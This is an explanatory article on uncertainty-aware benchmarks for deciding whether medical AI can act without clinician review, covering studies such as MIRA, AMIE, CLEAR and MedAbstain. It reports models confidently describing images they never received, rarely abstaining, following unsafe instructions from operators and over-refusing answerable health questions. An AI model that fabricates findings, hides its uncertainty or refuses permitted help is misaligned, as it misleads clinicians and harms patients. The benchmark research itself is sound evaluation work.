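# Uncertainty-aware benchmarks for judging whether medical AI is ready to decide on its own

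## Why accuracy does not show that a medical AI system can decide alone

Medical AI systems answer health questions, summarise records, suggest diagnoses and, in some recent designs, order tests and write prescriptions. Most of the newer ones run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to generate text. A clinician usually reviews the output before it affects a patient. An autonomous decision is a clinical decision that takes effect without that review, such as a prescription renewal that goes straight to the pharmacy or a message telling a patient that no appointment is needed. A few systems are already allowed to make such decisions within narrow limits.

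Developers and hospitals judge these systems largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. An ordinary benchmark measures how often the system's answers are right. An uncertainty-aware benchmark also measures whether the system declines to decide the cases it should not decide. This extra measurement is useful when a doctor supervises the system, and hard to do without when the system decides alone, because nobody else is there to notice a doubtful case.

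### Levels of autonomy

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical LLMs into four levels by what they are allowed to do.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain medicine in general terms, with no advice for a particular patient | Answer the question "What is MRI?" |
| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract and organise facts from records | List the medicines in a discharge note |
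| L2, decision support | Recommend something for a particular patient, without acting on it | Judge from a patient's summary whether an MRI scan is appropriate |
| L3, agent under supervision | Plan several steps and operate other software to prepare an action | Collect earlier results, draft an order and queue it for a clinician's signature |

Even at L3, the highest level on Ye and colleagues' scale, the order remains a draft until a clinician has independently reviewed it. They mention agents that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without such review, but only as a future prospect. The scale therefore has no level for deciding alone, and evidence that is good enough for L3 rests on the assumption that a person will catch the errors.

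That assumption is doubtful. Ye and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted automated suggestions too readily or grew so tired of alerts that they ignored them. Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that the realistic alternative is a hurried doctor signing a queue of drafts, which may offer little protection. Still, a hospital that removes a weak check needs to know how often the system errs, and on which patients.

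### What an accuracy score counts

MedQA, probably the best-known medical benchmark for LLMs, uses questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient and offers several answers, one of which counts as correct. Accuracy is the fraction of questions the model answers correctly.

Accuracy is calculated only from the chosen answers. Suppose one system recognises the disease from the description, while another does not and picks at random from five options. If the random pick is correct, both systems earn one mark. Over many such questions, guessing earns about a fifth of the marks and leaving the answers blank earns none, so models scored on accuracy learn to guess.

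Scores on MedQA are approaching the maximum. *From Small to Large* (November 2026) compared fourteen models, and the best scored 94.7%, up from 60.2% for Codex in 2022. Ten of the fourteen beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%, including a small model with nine billion parameters. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), MedQA no longer distinguishes between leading models. Scores on other question sets have risen less. On PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, the best 2026 model scored 81.6%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4 three years earlier.

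Models that do well on medical exams also score lower on tests that resemble clinical work. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Bang, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84–90% on licensing-style exams but 45–69% on practice-based tests. It concluded that autonomous deployment was not justifiable. The comparison is rough because the practice-based scores are not on the same scale as exam marks. The 60% for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, comes from marking against doctors' rubrics, while the figure of about 70% for MedAgentBench is a success rate on tasks in a simulated health record. The review's search also ended in August 2025, so the scores are for models that their makers have since replaced. The results therefore support only the modest conclusion that an exam mark is a poor substitute for the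 other measurements.

### Deciding some cases and handing over the rest

For example, a clinic might receive 100 messages from patients with a sore throat and use a system to decide whether each patient needs an appointment that day. The system might decide 70 of the cases alone, get 2 of those wrong, and pass the other 30 to a nurse.

A handover passes a case to a clinician, who then decides it. Abstention means only that the system declines to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know", so a patient whose case gets an abstention without a handover has nobody in charge of the decision. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, here 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, here 2 in 70, or 2.9%.

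Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The system got 68 of its 70 decisions right, or 97.1%, so it was well calibrated on them if it gave each one a confidence of 97%. If it gave each one 99.9%, it was overconfident, even though the decisions were the same.

The same system has an accuracy of only 68%, because the 30 cases it hands over don't count as correct. If it had to decide all 100 cases and got half of the 30 doubtful ones right, its accuracy would rise to 83%, but its wrong decisions would rise from 2 to 17. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would therefore pick the one that makes more mistakes.

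Selective risk alone would also mislead, because a system could bring it to zero by correctly deciding one easy case out of 100 and handing the other 99 to clinicians. Researchers therefore plot a risk–coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes as the system decides a larger share of cases. Ye and colleagues argue that 99% accuracy on 20% of the work is better than 80% accuracy on 80% of it. In 1,000 cases, the first system would make 200 decisions with 2 errors, and the second would make 800 decisions with 160 errors. They prefer the first because staff can see which cases need them, whereas the second system's 160 errors would be unmarked among the right answers. This preference is sensible, but it would leave clinicians with 800 cases instead of 200, and some of those patients would have to wait where clinicians are scarce.

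### What current systems can do

The strongest recent evidence that medical AI is capable comes from two papers published in *Nature* on 17 June 2026. One of them, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu et al., 2026), tested AMIE, a Google research system that talks with patients by text and plans their care. Actors played the patients in 100 scenarios of three visits each, and 21 primary care physicians worked through the same scenarios. After the first visit, specialists who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of scenarios, compared with 72% for the physicians. After the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%.

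These results are older than the publication date suggests. The preprint *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (March 2025) had already described the study, and AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the study's test of medication knowledge, the later general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 roughly matched AMIE, although they received the relevant drug labels and AMIE had to search for them.

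*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes and arranges admission. It was right in 88.9% of 574 emergency cases, which came from the records of a Boston hospital and covered eight diagnoses. On 311 of these cases it scored 87.8%, against 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both 2024 models, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*.

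Ferber and colleagues also tested admission decisions in a smaller experiment with 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is a safer error than sending home one who needs a bed. But with only 38 patients who needed admission, a system that missed 8% of such cases would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of missing none.

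In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that both studies used clean, complete cases, while real practice is full of missing and conflicting information, though he thought MIRA's gain in diagnostic accuracy was clear. The way Ferber and colleagues prepared their cases partly supports his objection. Two physicians reviewed 600 cases and removed 26 because the available data did not permit a diagnosis. This was reasonable for testing diagnosis, since the missing information had existed at the bedside and was absent only from the dataset. But those 26 cases are among the most interesting for testing autonomy, because the system should hand them over to a clinician.

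MIRA's accuracy was 88.9%, so it got about one diagnosis in nine wrong. The accuracy figure also does not show whether MIRA was less confident in those cases. If it was, a hospital could catch most of the errors by sending low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor. If it was equally confident in every diagnosis, no such rule would work.

Neither team recommends unsupervised use. Liévin and colleagues write that AMIE is not ready for clinical care, though they think such systems could eventually, either independently or alongside clinicians, provide continuity for patients who see a different doctor each time. Ferber and colleagues expect early use to consist of narrow tasks under explicit physician review.

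### Stress tests of high-scoring models

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, September 2025) tested whether a high score shows that a model has understood the cases it answered. The study used six benchmarks that pair medical questions with images such as X-rays and skin photographs, and measured how the scores of six models, including the then-new GPT-5, changed when the questions were altered. The main stress tests used questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. GPT-5's accuracy changed as follows.

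| Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image, 1,141 JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image, 175 NEJM questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reorder the answers to those 175, with no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Swap the image for one that supports a different answer, 40 NEJM questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

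The 175 questions are the most informative. Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the picture, so a model without it should have scored about 20% by guessing. GPT-5 got 66 right, nearly twice that rate, presumably because of patterns in how the questions were written or because some of them were in its training data. GPT-4o, an older model, got only 6 right (3.4%) because it mostly declined to answer. If GPT-5 answered every question, it also gave 109 wrong answers about images it had never received. GPT-5 was far more accurate, but GPT-4o's behaviour would be much safer in a clinic where a scan had failed to upload.

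Some of the other results are weaker evidence. The drop after reordering was 10 questions out of 175, which could be largely chance. Gu and colleagues concede that the replacement images may have been harder to read than the originals.

A more serious objection is that the prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options, so a model that guessed was following instructions. But in one test, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong answer with "Unknown", which allowed the models to abstain. GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Abstaining would have lowered its score, so the rise suggests that GPT-5 mostly ruled out "Unknown" as an unlikely answer and guessed among the rest. Accuracy also rose for three of the other four models in this test, but fell by about three points for o3.

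*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) answers the objection more directly by asking newer models about missing images without adding an instruction to choose an option. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra prompts common in benchmark testing, most did so in 90–100% of cases. In March 2026 the same team reported that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their benchmark scores when the images were missing, with medical benchmarks among the most affected. The team also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared it with on held-out questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

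Still, Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better than older ones, even under stress. Some abilities also hold up better than others. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026) found that GPT-5 was the only one of four leading models to reverse correct judgements when given contradictory information, which it did in 5 of 40 cases. Yet all four, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, recognised urgent cases about equally well under stress. That is encouraging for a system that sorts patients by urgency, and an exam score could not have shown it.

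### What most medical benchmarks leave out

Few benchmarks test for these failures, so a buyer usually cannot look up the results. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 medical benchmarks against MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria covering everything from a benchmark's design to its long-term upkeep. An LLM proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and three language-processing researchers with experience of clinical data corrected the scores.

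They found that 51 of the 56 benchmarks (91%) do not evaluate how a model handles uncertainty. Fifty do not test robustness, which is whether answers hold up under small changes to the input like those Gu and colleagues made. Forty-nine do not address contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. Nineteen measure only one dimension, such as accuracy.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and relies only on public documents, so a developer who checked for contamination but didn't publish the check would still fail that criterion. These limitations might change the result for a few benchmarks, but they would hardly reverse a count of 51 to 5.

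Newer benchmarks have begun to test more than medical knowledge. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists SCT-Bench, whose 750 questions test whether a model revises its judgement sensibly when it receives new and conflicting information. The paper warns that a system with near-perfect marks on multiple-choice knowledge tests may still do poorly on SCT-Bench. It also lists NOHARM, which tested 31 LLMs on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The models' recommendations had the potential to cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety results correlated only moderately with their scores on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks.

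## Choosing the clinical decisions that need this test

Testing a system's uncertainty takes a lot of expert time, because clinicians have to write cases in which the system should hold back and agree on which cases qualify. Some uses of medical AI don't justify the effort. If a system sends a wrong appointment reminder, the clinic can correct it by phone. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places such administrative work in the lowest of four risk tiers. The highest tier contains systems that act directly on patients or under time pressure, so their errors could cause immediate harm.

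Risk tiers show how much harm an error could do, but not whether holding back would prevent it. Passing a doubtful case to a clinician helps only if a clinician is available and the delay does less harm than the likely error. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* comes closer to what is needed, because it calls for more human review when an error would be severe or irreversible, when time is short or when the output is uncertain. A hospital can turn considerations like these into six questions about each decision it might automate:

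- How much worse is one error than the other?
- Can anyone undo the action?
- Can the system get more evidence in time?
- Can a clinician take the case, and how soon?
- How often does the available information settle the question?
- Would anyone notice an error later?

### What the answers imply

When a patient has chest pain, wrongly sending them home may be fatal, while an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an afternoon. Because these harms are so unequal, a system making this decision should abstain even when it is probably right. If the two errors are about equally harmful, accuracy is a reasonable guide.

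Doing nothing can be more harmful than following an AI model's advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), the paper behind the NOHARM benchmark, compares models with an imaginary adviser that always recommends doing nothing. That adviser risked severe harm in one case in 3.5, compared with one in 4.5 for the worst model and one in 11.5 for the best, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'*. About 77% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary blood test. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) gives a share above 80% for a later, larger version of the benchmark. Extra caution did not always help either, as GPT-5's advice became safer when the researchers told it to be less cautious.

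*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in the two models it had ranked beforehand as the most safety-trained. Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 scored 0.16 and 0.09 for harm caused by their advice, but 0.79 and 1.13 for harm caused by what they left out. Opus also did the scoring, which weakens the result somewhat. In both benchmarks, the harm comes mostly from missing advice. Handing the case to a doctor is safer, since the doctor can still order the missing test, but abstaining without a handover may be no better than doing nothing.

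Reversible actions require less certainty. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits AI decisions at several points in each patient's care, rates consequences as mild if they are minor, brief or easy to reverse. Unnecessary low-risk tests and short delays are examples. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription renewal before the patient collects it, but no one can undo a dose the patient has already taken.

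Sometimes the best response to doubt is to wait for more evidence. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* presented 104 difficult cases to models in stages. The best model identified the main diagnosis in 42.2% of cases from the history and physical examination alone, and the best result was 55.9% once basic laboratory and imaging results were available. If a patient is stable and the results will arrive within the hour, a system that waits for them should do better than one that decides at once.

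Models often fail to ask for missing information, but developers can change this. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework for getting models to hedge and seek context more readily. In tests limited to written cases, it raised one model's rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%.

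A clinical decision can be settled even when some information is missing. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this idea, using the scoring systems doctors use to add up risk factors. Suppose doctors treat at a score of 4 or more and the patient already has 5 points. A missing test that could only add points would change nothing, so the system should decide. If the patient has 3 points and the missing test could add 2, the system should hold back. When nearly every case is settled, the benchmark should mainly test for over-abstention, which means holding back even though the evidence settles the question. If few cases are settled, the system will hand over most of its work, and autonomy will save little time.

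A question can also stay open despite complete information, because doctors disagree about the answer. In a study reported in The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, models correctly advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases. They did worse where medical guidance was disputed, recommending an unnecessary thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases with small nodules found by chance. More facts about the patient would not settle such a dispute, so the developer has to choose a policy before anyone can mark the answers.

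The hospital has a chance to correct the system if errors show up quickly, but if an error could stay hidden for years, testing before release is almost the only protection.

### Six kinds of decision

The table gives typical answers for a well-staffed health service. They are generalisations, and a particular drug or clinic may differ.

| Decision | Costlier error | Can anyone undo it? | More evidence in time? | Clinician available? | Does the information settle it? | Would an error show? |
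|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a prescription | Renewing a drug that has become unsafe | Yes, until the patient takes it | Usually | Within days | Usually | Sometimes, as a side effect |
| Report a screening image as normal | Missing a cancer | Only by recalling the patient | Yes | Within days | Usually | Perhaps not for years |
| Triage a patient | Sending an emergency home | Often not | Sometimes | Within minutes or hours | Often not | Often, but too late |
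| Diagnose an unexplained illness | Depends on the disease | Depends on the treatment | Usually | Yes | Rarely at first | Often, when treatment fails |
| Adjust insulin continuously | Usually giving too much | Only partly, with sugar | Every few minutes | Rarely in time | Usually, if the sensor works | Within hours |
| Judge eligibility from a record | Depends on the purpose | Usually, on appeal | Yes, on request | Within days | Unless an entry is missing | Only if someone checks |

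Pilot programmes in Utah have begun to automate prescription renewal. When an AI holds back from deciding on a renewal, the request goes to a pharmacist or doctor. The risk from the delay depends on the drug. Missing a day of a cholesterol medicine rarely matters, but a patient who runs out of epilepsy medicine may have a seizure. A short emergency supply can cover the wait.

Clinicians appear to want this kind of handover. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), prescribers rated a system as substantially safer if it used calibrated confidence to decide which cases to hand over, and most would not permit autonomous prescribing without it. They wanted a summary of the competing options when the case was ambiguous, and leaned towards having the model abstain when it lacked relevant knowledge. These are opinions about safety, and the real effect on patients could differ.

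Screening is a more favourable setting, and some imaging systems already have approval to report normal images without a radiologist. If the system holds back, a radiologist reads the image, as they would have done anyway. The danger is that the system clears an image that shows cancer. If 6 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a program that labelled every mammogram normal would be 99.4% accurate and miss every cancer. A test for this task therefore needs many images with subtle cancers, even though such images are rare in practice.

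In triage, a system decides how urgently a patient needs care. A missed danger means treating an urgent patient as routine, and over-escalation means sending on a patient who needed only routine care. When the system holds back, it usually asks a nurse to assess the patient or treats the case as urgent until someone can. One such case has little effect, but too many lengthen the queue and make the sickest patients wait longer.

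A system diagnosing an unexplained illness can keep several possibilities open and order the next test instead of committing to a diagnosis. This can also cause harm. Dr Dean Ariel, a researcher on the study of unnecessary tests, pointed out that an unneeded MRI often finds a harmless disc bulge, which leads to worry and treatment.

Judgments made from records can have serious consequences even though nobody acts on the patient's body. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* covers one such judgment, whether a patient qualifies for payment for a cancer drug, and includes "undeterminable" as a possible outcome. Withholding a decision means requesting the missing document, and the patient may wait for treatment while the hospital finds it.

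Other record systems search for past mistakes. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* tested a system on 300 ambulance charts and reported 97.9% accuracy in finding overdoses of epinephrine (adrenaline). If such a system's answer is uncertain, a safety officer can read the chart the following week with little harm from the delay. A missed overdose is worse, because the hospital may never look at that chart again.

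### Different stages of a work-up

Diagnosis involves several decisions, and a system may be ready to make only some of them. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The study gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in steps, from the differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms) through testing to the final diagnosis and management. Each model worked through every case three times, producing 16,254 responses across all models.

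Failure rates were highest for the differential diagnosis, often above 80%, and lowest for the final diagnosis. TechTarget reported that the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive data. Part of the gap between the two stages comes from the marking. A response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that named five of six plausible diseases failed. In a regression on question-level accuracy, which seems to have given credit for partly correct answers, the gap was about 21 percentage points.

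Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early. They may be right, but the failure rate alone can't show this, because a model that kept too many diseases on its list would also have failed. The researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search switched off, which probably lowered the scores. But the cases are public and may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised the scores. The study had no human comparison group and did not measure the models' confidence.

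A different study suggests that early diagnosis is a relative strength. In work by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026 and summarised by epocrates, a model and attending physicians diagnosed 76 emergency department cases. At initial triage, when the least information was available, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0–55.3% for the physicians. It was still wrong in about 25 cases. The two studies are compatible, since a model can do worse early in a case than late and still do better than a doctor at the same point.

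Rao and colleagues also combine the stages into one score, called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in five categories as a pentagon and divide its area by that of a pentagon for perfect accuracy, so a model with 90% accuracy in every category scores 0.81. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64. PrIME-LLM scores differ more between models than plain accuracy does, but they rank the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98). The five separate figures are more useful for decisions about autonomy, because a hospital could let a system act at one stage and keep a clinician in charge of another.

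A high score for final diagnosis shows only how well an AI does once someone has ordered the right tests. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes that an AI should need separate permission to decide on its own for each combination of task, care pathway and hospital unit. This would take a lot of work to administer, but a result from a well-equipped emergency department may not hold on a ward where test results arrive the next day.

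### Systems that must always act

An automated insulin pump can't abstain in the ordinary sense, because giving no insulin is itself a dosing decision. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours. Frequently handing decisions to the user wouldn't work either. A pump that receives a glucose reading every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so handing over just 1% of them would interrupt the user about three times a day, sometimes at night.

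Such a system needs a safe default, an action chosen in advance for times when it is unsure. A pump that loses its sensor signal might sound an alarm and return to the steady background rate that a clinician programmed. The default has its own risks, since a rate that suits an ordinary day may be too high after the patient has gone for a long run. A test should check whether the pump detects a faulty sensor, how quickly it switches to the default, and how long the patient stays safe afterwards. Harm under the default should count against the system, or it could improve its score by switching whenever dosing became difficult.

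Insulin from earlier doses also keeps working, so several small corrections may each be reasonable yet together cause dangerously low blood sugar. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* discusses this general problem. It recommends restricting a system's authority before the safe ways of correcting its course run out, and confirming that a human has actually taken over. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown whether this is safer than existing safeguards.

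### Places without enough clinicians

Handing over a case works only if someone can take it. Suppose a well-calibrated system is 70% confident that it has the right treatment for a child with a fever. If a doctor who is right 90% of the time can see the child within an hour, handover is better. If the nearest such doctor is a day's journey away and half of families can't make the trip, handover leads to the right treatment for only 45% of children. This calculation leaves out children who would recover untreated and those whom the wrong treatment would harm, but it shows why the same confidence can justify different actions in different places.

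The access argument for autonomy is that medical AI should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. Rich countries have shortages too. Applied Health Intelligence's *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence* reports that the UK has one specialist per 91,175 people for a group of conditions that includes traumatic brain injury and cerebrovascular disease. NOHARM also supports the argument, because it found that every model was safer than doing nothing. However, its cases came from Stanford patients whose own doctors had already examined them and written to a specialist, so the finding is weak evidence about patients in a village with no doctor.

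Opponents reply that a place short of doctors is usually also short of laboratories and follow-up care, so the system would have less evidence and fewer people would notice its errors. Its patients may also differ from those in its training data. Maximin Lange, one of BODHI's developers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that models gave recommendations for such patients with the same numerical confidence as for textbook cases. The 70% in the example would then be wrong, and so would the decision based on it.

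Another reply is that AI can improve access by helping existing clinicians. In a Pakistani trial with 58 physicians, those who used an LLM scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning on six written cases, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The trial also offers some support for autonomy, because the LLM alone did better overall than the physicians who used it, although those physicians did better in about a third of cases.

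*From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to avoid autonomous diagnosis, autonomous prescribing and unsupervised triage without formal evidence and governance. That seems right even where doctors are scarce, though the evidence should include a comparison with the care people receive there. A lack of clinicians can justify accepting more errors than a city hospital would, but it makes calibration more important, because the system has to determine which patients should travel for care.

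### Doubtful answers and unsafe requests

Systems also decline to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. *When silence is safer*, a review of research on abstention in healthcare, distinguishes uncertainty-driven abstention, where a model withholds an answer because its confidence is low, from safety-driven abstention, where it declines because the information could lead to harm.

The review's evaluation framework covers both. In one scenario, a user asks for a child's ibuprofen dose without giving the child's age or weight. The system should ask for the missing facts and can answer once it has them. In another, someone with a deep cut asks how to stitch it at home. The system should decline and direct the person to professional care, even if it could describe the procedure accurately, because greater confidence would not make the answer appropriate. The framework also includes harmless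 questions, such as the difference between a cold and flu, to identify systems that refuse too readily.

A benchmark that counts every refusal as the same kind of abstention would confuse these abilities. A model trained to avoid sensitive topics could appear aware of its uncertainty while guessing confidently at routine doses. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the opposite fault, refusing health questions that a model could answer safely. Safety training also does not reliably protect models from bad evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models counterfactual medical evidence and found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 outputs. The evidence often misled the models.

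The organisation that runs an autonomous system may give it unsafe instructions. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 20 models instructions that could conflict with patient safety, such as skipping recommended blood tests to reduce workload. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices*, 16.6% of responses were potentially harmful, and a brief safety reminder lowered this to 10.1%. A confidence threshold would not prevent the remaining cases, because a model can be sure of its instructions even when following them is wrong.

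Some questions fall outside the system's job even when it could answer them confidently and safely. *RESPECT*, a chatbot that explains consent forms to people joining medical research, uses the term "appropriate refusal" for recognising when a question needs a clinician's judgment. Similarly, a prescription renewal system that receives a message about new chest pain should pass it on urgently, however confident it is about the cause.

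## Writing cases in which the right answer may be to hold back

Ordinary exam questions can't show whether a system holds back, because each one has a correct answer and enough information to find it. Developers can remove the correct option or a fact about the patient from such a question. They can also ask a question about a real medical record and leave the system to work out whether the record answers it. Each method is more realistic than the one before, but makes the right answer harder to establish.

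### Removing the correct option

Suppose a question offers four diagnoses and pneumonia is the correct one. A developer replaces "pneumonia" with "None of the above" and changes nothing else. A model that can diagnose the patient should now choose the new option, because its diagnosis is no longer listed. Software can make this change to thousands of questions, so doctors don't have to write new ones.

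In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three question sets: MedQA; MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams; and the hardest, the JAMA Clinical Challenges, which describe a difficult real case and ask "What would you do next?" They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how often each model chose the correct answer when it was among the options and how often it abstained when it was not, and they call the gap between the two rates the humility deficit. A model that finds the right answer 80% of the time but abstains on only 50% of the altered questions has a deficit of 30 points.

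The wording of the abstention option made a large difference. In JAMA cases where the other three options were all wrong, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time when the fourth option was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Random guessing would give 25%, so GPT-5.2 asked for help less often than chance. A developer who gives a system a way to call a clinician therefore can't assume the system will use it as readily as it rejects a list of answers.

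These figures need care because the three phrases don't mean the same thing. If a model has identified that the right answer is missing, "I don't know" would be an odd way to report that. Guo and colleagues treat the phrases as equivalent because each avoids acting on a wrong answer. That makes sense for safety, but a low rate of "I don't know" doesn't by itself prove overconfidence.

In another, more direct experiment, the researchers offered the models both "None of the above" and "I don't know" and told them when to use each. On average, the models chose "I don't know" in 5–9% of cases, depending on the question set, and a wrong answer in 52–71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Only four of the 17 models responded to the extra option as one would expect, by moving some of their other choices to it. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose wrong answers slightly more often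 after the researchers added it.

Guo and colleagues also report that the humility deficit tends to grow with model size, and conclude that larger models won't solve the problem. But the deficit is a poor measure of danger. A small model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on both tests and so has no deficit. GPT-5.2 has a large deficit, mainly because it is very accurate when the right answer is present, yet it rejected the wrong answers about 50% of the time, twice as often as the guesser would. The abstention rate itself is more useful to a hospital, and 50% is a poor rate.

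A further weakness is that removing the best answer does not make the others unacceptable. If the best next step is a biopsy and the list no longer includes it, a doctor might reasonably choose a scan. The researchers did not examine how close each wrong option was to the right one, so some of the choices they counted as errors may be defensible.

MedQAbstain avoids this objection in one of its tests. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) also removed the correct option, but replaced it with "I abstain" and presented abstaining as a safety-critical choice with consequences for the patient. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question, so that no answer could be defended as second best. The result resembles the experiments with missing images, in which models described X-rays that nobody had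 given them.

Doctors in clinics often lack a piece of information about the patient, but they don't get blank questions and rarely see a list of diagnoses with the right one removed.

### Removing a fact about the patient

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark built from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose loss would most obscure the answer, and rewrote the question without it. Each question has four versions, which separate the effect of the missing fact from the effect of allowing the tested model to abstain.

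| | No abstention option | Abstention option added |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | The original exam question | Tests whether the option itself changes the model's behaviour |
| Key fact removed | Tests whether the model becomes less certain | Tests whether the model abstains when it should |

The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that returns a larger set of plausible answers when the model is less sure. Adding the abstention option generally increased uncertainty much more than removing the key fact did. This is the wrong way round for a clinical system, whose uncertainty should depend on what it knows about the patient and hardly at all on which answer options it is given.

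Larger models did not consistently do better. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step also made little difference, and turning on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen models made them abstain slightly less often. The instructions may be part of the problem, because the basic prompt did not encourage caution. It told models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it. A prompt written for a clinic might have produced more abstention.

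Machcha and colleagues also asked people to check a sample of 50 questions, using answers from the Qwen models. The annotators thought an expert would abstain on 38 of the 49 altered questions they labelled, each of which had its key fact removed. The models abstained on only 7 of the altered questions, including 5 of those 38, and answered the other 33.

The other 11 questions are a problem for the method. GPT-4.1-mini had tried to remove the most important fact from each, but the annotators thought a clinician could still answer them with confidence. A benchmark that accepted only abstention on altered questions would have the wrong answer for about one in five of them and would penalise the models that reasoned best.

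### When the missing fact doesn't matter

Missing information justifies abstention only if it could change the decision. ClinDet-Bench, the scoring-system benchmark by Watanabe and colleagues, applies this principle by comparing the lowest and highest total scores that the missing items allow (S_min and S_max) with the score needed to meet the criterion (T).

- If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing items turn out to be.
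- If S_max < T, the patient can't meet it.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the missing items could change the answer, and the system should hold back.

The CHADS₂ score is a simple example. It estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each add one point. A previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") adds two. A total of 2 or more means high risk. The table applies the rule to four patients aged 65, who get no points for age.

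| What the record contains | What is unknown | Possible score | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stroke, no heart failure, normal blood pressure | Diabetes | 2–3 | High risk |
| High blood pressure, no stroke or heart failure | Diabetes | 1–2 | Hold back |
| No stroke or heart failure, normal blood pressure | Diabetes | 0–1 | Not high risk |
| Age only | Everything else | 0–5 | Hold back |

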